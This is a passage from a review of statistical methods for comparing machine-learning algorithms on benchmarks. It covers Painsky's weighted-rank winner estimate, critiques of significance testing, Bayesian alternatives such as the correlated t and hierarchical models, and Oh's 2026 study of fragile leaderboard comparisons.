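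An algorithm's share of wins also depends on which other algorithms are in the pool. On BeyondArena, TabICLv2 won 23.5% of the datasets and D is 13.9 points, so the simple formula would keep TabICLv2 and TabPFN-2.6. It would exclude the RealMLP ensemble, which won 7.0%. Two other versions of RealMLP won the equivalent of another 9.4 datasets. If the ensemble had been the only version in the pool and had won those too, its share would be 13.6%, enough to make it a candidate. Painsky's decision to keep one version of each algorithm is therefore essential to the method.

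### Predicting the winner on a new dataset

Painsky (2026) argues in *Who is the Winning Algorithm?* that a significant difference on the tested datasets does not necessarily mean that an algorithm will do better on a future one. If A beats B on 120 of 200 datasets, a sign test gives p = 0.006, but B will still win on about 40% of new datasets of the same kind. An equally common problem in practice is that someone has to choose an algorithm when no difference is significant, and still needs the best available guess.

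The obvious guess is the algorithm with the most wins. Painsky argues that second and third places also contain information, and estimates an algorithm's probability of winning as

(w₁r₁ + w₂r₂ + w₃r₃)/n

where r₁, r₂ and r₃ are the numbers of datasets on which it came first, second and third. The weights add up to 1, and a lower place never has a larger weight than a higher one. To choose them, the researcher leaves out one dataset at a time, estimates the probabilities from the rest, and finds the weights that give the highest probability, on a logarithmic scale, to the actual winners of the omitted datasets.

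Painsky's introductory example has three algorithms and five datasets. One algorithm comes first once and second four times, and another comes first twice and third three times. Counting only wins, their estimated probabilities of winning are 20% and 40%. If first, second and third places are instead weighted by 0.48, 0.33 and 0.19, which Painsky found for a different benchmark, the estimates become 36% and 31%, reversing the order.

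The estimate is biased, because an algorithm that always comes second gets a probability of w₂ even though it never wins. But the estimate is less noisy than counting wins, which helps most when there are few datasets or several algorithms are about equally good. With many datasets, or one dominant algorithm, the weight moves to first places and the two methods agree.

Painsky tested the method by estimating the probabilities from some of the datasets in a benchmark and scoring them on the rest. The score is the average negative logarithm of the probability given to the actual winner, so lower is better. Borda count, which awards points by rank, and the Bradley–Terry model did worse than counting wins on all three benchmarks.

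| Benchmark | Counting wins | Painsky's method | Borda count | Bradley–Terry | p, Painsky's method against counting wins |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| TabZilla | 1.86 | 1.78 | 1.91 | 1.97 | 0.0075 |
| Fernández-Delgado and colleagues, 51 classifiers | 3.34 | 3.32 | 3.46 | 3.51 | 0.07 |
| The benchmark won by AutoGluon | 2.45 | 2.42 | 2.59 | 2.72 | 0.01 |

The improvements are small. On TabZilla, the typical probability given to the actual winner rises from 15.6% to 16.9%, and on the second benchmark from 3.5% to 3.6%. Counting wins assigns zero probability to an algorithm that has never won, so the score is infinite if that algorithm wins an omitted dataset. The scores in the table are finite, which implies some adjustment, and the size of the improvement may depend on it. The p values should also be treated with caution, because estimates from overlapping sets of datasets are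 not independent.

Painsky assumes that the rankings on separate datasets are independent draws from one distribution. The datasets omitted in the experiments come from the same benchmark as the others, so the experiments test prediction only for new datasets of the same kind. *Beyond IID* reports a harder test, which compared 49 datasets from an older benchmark, TabArena, with 20 newly added ones that met the same criteria for size and type of task. The foundation models led on the older datasets, but RealMLP beat them on the new ones. The paper attributes this to the new datasets being larger, with more columns and more complicated categories. Another possible explanation is that developers had adapted the foundation models to the older datasets, and the comparison can't separate the two.

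A practitioner may do better to choose a method that did well on similar problems than to choose the overall winner. *Reassessing the Validity of Spurious Correlations Benchmarks* (2024) tested this with methods that stop classifiers from relying on misleading cues, such as the background of a photograph. For each of eight datasets, it compared the method that had won on the most similar other benchmark with the method that had the best overall average. On five of the eight, the first method was more accurate on its worst group of examples. This is weak evidence, but the approach does not require the practitioner's problem to be a random draw from a population of problems.

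## The case for abandoning significance tests

When Demšar recommended his tests in 2006, he knew that some statisticians wanted researchers to stop testing for significance because people misread the results or rely on them too heavily. He replied briefly that a test, if run correctly and interpreted cautiously, gives some reassurance that a result isn't random. He added that test results should not determine which papers are published, since an algorithm can have merits that no test measures. In 2017, he and three colleagues called on the field to abandon the tests.

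### Drummond's criticisms

Chris Drummond, a researcher at the National Research Council Canada, was already arguing against the tests in 2006. In *Machine Learning as an Experimental Science (Revisited)*, he described the usual experiment as a "bake-off" in which researchers run two algorithms on some UCI datasets, test the difference on each, and declare the one with more significant wins better. He objected to the performance measure, the significance test and the benchmark data.

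A single score such as the error rate leaves out how serious different mistakes are, how stable the classifier is, and how easily a person can understand it. Early machine-learning researchers cared a great deal about ease of understanding. Drummond thought interest in it had declined partly because nobody could measure it.

Drummond repeated the psychologist Jacob Cohen's list of common mistakes about significance tests. People take p for the probability that the null hypothesis is true, take 1 − p for the probability that a replication would succeed, and think that rejecting the null hypothesis proves their theory. Drummond added that two algorithms nearly always differ a little, so a test will detect a difference if there are enough data. Even a real difference may have an uninteresting cause, because authors often tune their own algorithm carefully and leave the other at its default settings.

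The tests also assume random samples, but the Splice dataset from the UCI repository has equal numbers of positive and negative examples, while the ratio in real DNA is about 1 to 20.

Only the criticism of the tests themselves is a reason to abandon them, because a paper without p values would still depend on a narrow measure, unequal tuning and unrepresentative data. As an immediate remedy, Drummond proposed reporting confidence intervals, which show the size of a difference as well as its uncertainty. In Demšar's C4.5 example, the paired t test gives p = 0.014, while the matching 95% interval puts the average gain in AUC from tuning m between 0.004 and 0.027. A reader can use the interval to decide whether tuning is worth the effort.

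In 2010, Drummond and Japkowicz returned to the subject in *Warning*, which they wrote as a debate between two positions, partly because they couldn't agree on every point. Under the first, Revision, researchers would keep the tests but learn enough statistics to choose the right one for each case, and would collect more real data. Under the second, Reform, they would give up null hypothesis tests in all but a few cases. They would favour exploratory experiments to find out when and why an algorithm works, and artificial data, which needs no statistical analysis because researchers can generate it without limit.

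Unlimited artificial data would remove sampling error, but only for problems the researcher has invented. Abandoning significance tests would also leave readers to judge graphs and tables by eye, which is risky when an error rate measured on 100 examples can easily be 4 percentage points off.

### The arguments of 2017

Demšar expressed doubts about significance tests in a 2008 paper, *On the Appropriateness of Statistical Tests in Machine Learning*. He wrote it for a workshop in Helsinki where Drummond (2008) described "benchmark statistical testing" as an orthodoxy that textbooks teach and reviewers enforce. In *Time for a change*, published in its final form in 2017, Demšar, Alessio Benavoli, Giorgio Corani and Marco Zaffalon cited the 2008 paper for the view that the tests had "proved inadequate for many reasons". They recommended Bayesian analysis instead.

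Their main example compares naive Bayes with AODE on 54 datasets. Ten-fold cross-validation repeated ten times gives 100 differences in accuracy on each dataset. The difference is significant on 19 of the 54 by the corrected t test.

Their most serious objection is that a p value doesn't measure what researchers want to know, which is how probable it is that one algorithm is better. It is calculated by assuming that the algorithms are equal. Suppose that four in five new ideas make no difference, and that a test at the 5% level detects half of the real improvements. Out of 100 ideas, the 80 useless ones give 4 significant results and the 20 useful ones give 10, so 29% of the significant results are false. The objection is correct, but the 29% depends on the assumption that four in five ideas are useless. Nobody knows the real proportion, and any method that gives the probability of a hypothesis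 has to start from a similar assumption.

Like Drummond, they argue that the null hypothesis is practically always false, so researchers learn nothing new by rejecting it. This objection is weaker than it sounds, because nobody knows beforehand which algorithm is better, and a significant result is also evidence of which one is. The argument is stronger when the difference is trivial. For example, J48 and a variant called grafted J48 have almost the same accuracy on nearly all of the 54 datasets, yet a Wilcoxon test over them gives p < 0.001.

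"Time for a Change" uses the hepatitis dataset to show that more results can make a small difference significant. With 15 of the 100 differences, p is 0.077, and with all 100 it is 0.048, although AODE leads by only 0.2 points. The general point is right, but the example is weak because t rises only from about 1.9 to 2.0. The correction for overlapping training sets limits what extra splits can add, and most of the fall in p comes from the extra degrees of freedom.

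A p value also does not show the size of a difference or its uncertainty. The p values for ecoli and iris are similarly low, but the individual differences range from −25 to +10 points on ecoli and only from −7 to 0 on iris. The four conclude that the uncertainty on ecoli is large enough to include no effect, but this confuses the spread of individual results with the uncertainty of their mean. The mean difference on ecoli is 7.3 points in AODE's favour, and the reported p value implies a 95% interval of about 3 to 11 points, which excludes zero. That interval cannot be calculated from the p value alone.

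Two further complaints are that a nonsignificant result doesn't show whether two algorithms are equivalent, and that the 5% threshold is only a convention. The proposed Bayesian tests address both.

### A Bayesian t test for one dataset

A Bayesian analysis starts with a prior distribution, which describes how plausible each possible difference between the classifiers is before the experiment. It then uses the data to update these plausibilities, which gives the posterior distribution.

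The Bayesian correlated t test treats the n cross-validation differences as normal variables with mean μ, variance σ² and correlation ρ between any two. The data cannot determine ρ, because the likelihood is highest at ρ = 0 whatever the results are, so the test uses Nadeau and Bengio's value. With a flat prior, which treats every value of μ as equally plausible, the posterior for μ is a t distribution with n − 1 degrees of freedom. Its centre is the mean difference and its scale is

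s√(1/n + ρ/(1 − ρ))

which is the standard error from the corrected resampled t test.

The researcher then chooses a region of practical equivalence, a range of differences too small to matter. The four use 1 percentage point in either direction. The share of the posterior inside that range is the probability that the algorithms are practically equivalent, and the shares on either side are the probabilities that one or the other is better by more than a point.

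On the anneal dataset, naive Bayes is less accurate than AODE by an average of 1.94 points, with a standard deviation of 1.583. With n = 100 and ρ = 0.1, the scale is

1.583 × √(0.01 + 0.111) = 0.551

so t = −3.52 and p = 0.00065. The edge of the region, at −1, is 1.71 standard errors above the centre of the posterior, and 95.4% of the distribution lies below it. The probability is therefore 0.954 that AODE is better by more than a point, 0.046 that the two are practically equivalent, and practically zero that naive Bayes is better by more than a point.

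The table gives the same calculation for three more datasets, using their published means and p values. A negative difference favours AODE.

| Dataset | Mean difference | p | AODE better by over 1 point | Within 1 point | Naive Bayes better by over 1 point |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anneal | −1.94 | 0.0007 | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.00 |
| Hepatitis | −0.21 | 0.048 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| Audiology | −0.26 | 0.622 | 0.08 | 0.91 | 0.01 |
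| Breast cancer | +0.47 | 0.598 | 0.05 | 0.68 | 0.27 |

The difference on the hepatitis dataset is statistically significant but too small to matter. The p-values for the audiology and breast cancer datasets are nearly the same, but the evidence that the classifiers are equivalent is much stronger on audiology.

None of this requires Bayesian statistics. With the flat prior, the probability that the true difference has the opposite sign to the measured one is exactly half the two-sided p value, and the 95% posterior interval is identical to the 95% confidence interval. On the hepatitis dataset, that interval runs from −0.42 to just below 0. A researcher who had set a margin of 1 point would conclude that the two algorithms are equivalent, as Asare and colleagues did with their endoscopy classifiers. The four acknowledge that the numbers are the same but argue that the difference lies in how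 they are interpreted. The region of practical equivalence probably matters more than the interpretation, and frequentists can use it too.

To see how often the conclusions change, they compared five classifiers in pairs on each of the 54 datasets, making 540 comparisons. They accepted a conclusion when its posterior probability exceeded 0.95.

| Corrected t test | Number | Practically different | Practically equivalent | No decision |
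| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Significant | 199 | 142 | 6 | 51 |
| Not significant | 341 | 0 | 74 | 267 |

The Bayesian test yields 222 decisions and the t test 199, a difference that proponents of the Bayesian test count in its favour. However, 43 of the 222 come from comparing J48 with its grafted variant, where equivalence is unsurprising. Without that pair, the Bayesian test yields 179 decisions and the t test 195. Most nonsignificant results remain undecided under either method because the data are too weak.

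### Sign and signed-rank tests for many datasets

The Bayesian sign test sorts the datasets into three groups by their mean difference. From the published figures, AODE beats naive Bayes by more than a point on 24 of the 54 datasets, naive Bayes beats AODE by more than a point on 3, and the two are within a point of each other on 27. The researcher wants the three shares in the population of datasets. Their posterior is a Dirichlet distribution, which describes uncertainty about shares that add up to 1, with parameters

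(24, 27 + s, 3)

Here s is the strength of the prior. The four set it to 0.5, which is like adding one dataset on which the classifiers tie and giving it half the weight of a real one.

The signed-rank version uses pairs of datasets. If zᵢ is the mean difference on dataset i and r is the half-width of the region of practical equivalence, the share in which AODE is practically better is

θ = Σᵢ Σⱼ wᵢwⱼ × [1 if zᵢ + zⱼ < −2r, otherwise 0]

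It is the weighted share of pairs whose average difference favours AODE by more than r. The weights w follow a Dirichlet distribution, which represents uncertainty about how common each kind of dataset is. A computer draws 150,000 sets of weights, calculates the three shares for each, and counts how often each share is the largest.

For naive Bayes and AODE, the largest share is the one in which AODE is practically better in 90% of the draws, and the one in which the two are equivalent in 10%. The prior has little effect, since moving its imaginary dataset to either extreme changes the 90% by about one percentage point.

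The choice of test matters far more. By the sign test, the probability is about 0.69 that equivalence is the most common outcome. The signed-rank test reverses this because it averages results in pairs, so a large win counts in many of them. AODE's largest win, by 17 points, puts the average above 1 point in every pair that includes it. A reader told that AODE is practically better "with probability 90%" might expect it to win by more than a point on nine datasets out of ten, but it did so on fewer than half.

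The Bayesian signed-rank test does not assume that differences are symmetric, which is an advantage over the Wilcoxon test. But like the Wilcoxon test, it does not estimate the average difference, so when the differences are skewed, the winner can still have the lower average score.

### A model that joins the two levels

Both of these tests reduce each dataset to one mean difference and ignore how precisely the researcher measured it. The hierarchical model keeps all the cross-validation results. Within dataset i, the differences follow the correlated t test's model, with their own mean μᵢ and standard deviation σᵢ. The means come from a t distribution across datasets:

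μᵢ ~ t(μ₀, σ₀, ν)

where μ₀ is the average difference in the population of datasets, σ₀ measures how much the difference varies between them, and ν determines how common extreme datasets are. A low ν prevents one extreme dataset from having much influence on μ₀. The researcher gives these parameters wide priors and estimates everything together by simulation.

The model moves each dataset's estimate towards the overall average, and moves the least precise estimates the most. A simplified version uses normal distributions and assumes that the true differences have a mean of −1.5 points and a standard deviation of 2. On anneal, where the measured difference is −1.94 with a standard error of 0.55, the estimate becomes −1.91. On a small dataset about the storage of squash, where the measured difference is −5.6 with a standard error of about 5.7, it becomes −1.9. The Wilcoxon test would have given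 the squash result one of the highest ranks.

The four prefer the hierarchical model because it uses more of the information. The model took about three minutes per pair on a standard computer, compared with less than a second for the signed-rank test. In the table, the three probabilities in each set are, in order, that the first classifier is practically better, that the two are equivalent, and that the second is practically better.

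| Pair | Wilcoxon p | Bayesian signed-rank | Hierarchical |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Naive Bayes and AODE | < 0.001 | 0.000, 0.103, 0.897 | 0.00, 0.28, 0.72 |
| AODE and hidden naive Bayes | 0.654 | 0.001, 0.956, 0.042 | 0.00, 1.00, 0.00 |
| AODE and J48 | 0.077 | 0.911, 0.026, 0.063 | 0.46, 0.51, 0.03 |
| Hidden naive Bayes and J48 | 0.067 | 0.966, 0.015, 0.019 | 0.91, 0.07, 0.02 |
| J48 and grafted J48 | < 0.001 | 0.000, 1.000, 0.000 | 0.00, 1.00, 0.00 |

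The last row is the strongest evidence for the new methods, since they correctly identify a highly significant difference as negligible. The row for AODE and J48 is less reassuring. The signed-rank test gives a probability of 0.91 that AODE is practically better, while the hierarchical model makes equivalence slightly more probable. The four attribute this to noise in the cross-validation results, which only the hierarchical model takes into account. That is plausible, but a researcher could still choose whichever Bayesian test gives the preferred answer, just as others choose between the t test and the Wilcoxon test.

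The hierarchical model also has two older problems. It uses Nadeau and Bengio's approximate value of ρ, and the datasets are not a random sample of the population that its μ₀ describes.

### What the researcher still has to choose

Under the flat prior, a difference of 30 points is as plausible as one of half a point, which few researchers believe. Suppose someone thinks there is about a two-thirds chance that the difference on anneal is within 1 point of zero, and so uses a normal prior centred on zero with a standard deviation of 1 point. The probability that AODE is better by more than a point then falls from 0.954 to about 0.84, which is too low for a decision.

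The width of the region matters at least as much. On anneal, the probability that AODE is practically better is 0.995 if half a point counts as important, but only 0.46 if the limit is 2 points. The four say that 1 point seems reasonable for classification and that other fields may need another value. Even in classification, 1 point isn't always reasonable, because lowering the error rate from 1.5% to 0.6% removes more than half of the errors, but the difference still falls inside the region.

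Thresholds also return, and the four concede that any automatic rule brings back some of the "black and white thinking" they object to. Their threshold of 0.95 is more lenient than it looks, because when the region of equivalence has little effect, a probability of 0.95 for one direction corresponds to a two-sided p value of 0.10. Hidden naive Bayes can therefore be practically better than J48 with probability 0.966 when the Wilcoxon test gives p = 0.067.

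Assigning losses to decisions gives the probability threshold a meaning that the 5% significance level lacks. Suppose a wrong decision has a loss of 20 units and making no decision has a loss of 1. Deciding in favour of a conclusion with probability P then has an expected loss of 20(1 − P), which is below 1 only when P exceeds 0.95. If the loss from a wrong decision were only 5 units, the threshold would be 0.80. Researchers still choose the losses, but readers can see them and object.

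The four also claim that Bayesian results do not depend on the researcher's plans. Given the same results, a researcher who always meant to use 20 datasets and one who kept adding datasets until AODE looked better would need different p values but get the same posterior. This is partly a weakness, because with a flat prior and no region of equivalence, someone who checks after every new dataset will eventually find a probability above 0.975 for one of two equal algorithms. A region of equivalence gives some protection, because more data on two equal algorithms make equivalence more probable.

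It is also their main safeguard when a study compares many pairs. They mention a model that would analyse all the classifiers together and pull the estimated differences between them closer together, but leave it for future research. Unlike Holm's procedure, running a separate Bayesian test on each pair does not limit the chance of at least one false finding.

Neumann (2020) proposes the smaller change of keeping hypothesis tests but reporting effect sizes and power with them. A corrected test with a confidence interval and a margin fixed beforehand would address the complaints about effect size, uncertainty and equivalence. It would not give the probability that an algorithm is better, which requires a prior.

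### Whether a significant result would happen again

Cohen's list of mistakes included treating 1 − p as the probability of a successful replication, which is actually much lower. Suppose a researcher repeats a study with new data and the same sample size, knowing nothing about the true difference except the first result. In large samples, the chance of another significant result in the same direction is 50% if the first p value was 0.05, 67% if it was 0.01, and 83% if it was 0.001.

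Daniel Berrar applied this idea to classifier comparisons in a 2024 paper, *Estimating the Replication Probability of Significant Classification Benchmark Experiments*. He showed that results with p values just below the threshold have a low probability of replication, as Oh (2026) notes in *Position*. Replication in this sense is a harder standard than Bouckaert's replicability, because the second study uses new data.

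Berrar's finding is a good reason to distrust a single p value of 0.04, but not a reason to prefer Bayesian tests. With a flat prior, a two-sided p value of 0.05 corresponds to a posterior probability of 0.975 for one direction, and the chance that a new study reaches 0.975 again is the same 50%.

### Practice in 2026

Most researchers have not followed the 2017 advice. The 2026 comparison of explanation methods described earlier used the Nemenyi test, and the curators of BeyondArena began with a Friedman test. In *Best Practices for Empirical Meta-Algorithmic Research*, Eimer, Schäpermeier and colleagues (2025) still list Demšar's 2006 paper as a reference for comparing models. They also warn against the hypothesis "our method is better", because it doesn't specify where, how or why.

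Williams (2026), in *A Review of and Best Practices for Comparing Machine Learning Models*, recommends Bayesian analysis but reports a more basic problem. Only one of five papers that Williams reviewed for a leading conference compared its models satisfactorily.

Authors also still treat tests as proof. Du and Yang (2026) introduce a new classifier in *Sparse ε insensitive zone bounded asymmetric elastic net support vector machines* and write in the abstract that statistical tests "confirm its superiority". In an ICML 2026 paper about claims of this kind, Oh argues that calling a model "state of the art" implies more than a higher average score, and that the evidence often doesn't support these further implications even when a significance test is correct.

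Oh took ten public leaderboards as they stood at the end of 2025 and compared the top 20 models on each in pairs, or 14 models on the two forecasting leaderboards. For each pair, Oh checked three properties of the model with the better average:

- **Effect size.** The mean difference divided by the standard deviation of the differences across datasets should be above 0.2.
- **Win rate.** The model should win on more than 60% of the datasets.
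- **Breakdown point.** It should take the removal of more than 20% of the datasets to reverse the order of the averages.

Oh calls a pair fragile if it fails any of these checks. Demšar's C4.5 example passes them all. The version with m tuned has an effect size of 0.76 and wins on 71% of the datasets. Plain C4.5 would catch up only if the eight datasets that favour tuning most (57% of the total) were removed.

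Many pairs on the leaderboards do much worse.

| Leaderboard | Datasets or tasks | Wilcoxon p < 0.05 | Fragile pairs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| HELM MMLU (language models) | 57 | 75% | 39% |
| Open VLM (images and text) | 29 | 64% | 42% |
| LiveBench (language models) | 21 | 49% | 44% |
| Open ASR (speech recognition) | 8 | 9% | 46% |
| VBench (video generation) | 16 | 36% | 54% |
| TabArena, regression | 13 | 38% | 58% |
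| TabArena, more than two classes | 8 | 7% | 59% |
| TabArena, two classes | 30 | 44% | 61% |
| TSFM-Bench, absolute error (forecasting) | 72 | 58% | 62% |
| TSFM-Bench, squared error (forecasting) | 72 | 65% | 75% |

Of the 1,702 pairs, 891 (52%) are fragile. Pairs are often both significant and fragile. On TSFM-Bench with squared error, 59 of the 91 pairs are significant and 68 are fragile, so at least 36 are both. Squared error gives great weight to a few datasets with very large errors, so one model can have the better average because of those few datasets while the other model wins on most of the rest.

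On HELM MMLU, the failure rates were about the same whether Oh used 7 of the 57 subjects or all of them. The rates were highest among the top ten models, whose developers are most likely to claim superiority.

The effect-size check adds less than it appears to. The paired t statistic is the effect size multiplied by the square root of the number of datasets. With fewer than about 100 datasets, as on all ten leaderboards, any pair that fails the check would also fail to reach significance in a paired t test. The check also doesn't measure practical importance, because a model that gains a tenth of a point on every dataset, with almost no variation, has a very large effect size. A region of practical equivalence would show how small that gain is.

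One would also expect a high rate of fragile pairs near the top of any leaderboard. If two models are equally good, one will still have the higher average, and the pair ought to fail. Oh measured how often differences between leading models are unreliable, but did not check how many of those differences anyone had claimed as an advance. The results therefore show that unsupported claims would be easy to make, but not how common they are.

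Oh proposes that authors write "ranks first on this benchmark" when that is all they have shown, and report the win rate and effect size beside it. They would not have to pass the three checks before publishing or run new experiments. But bold claims help papers get accepted, so Oh thinks individual authors will not change their wording unless conferences ask reviewers to compare it with the evidence.
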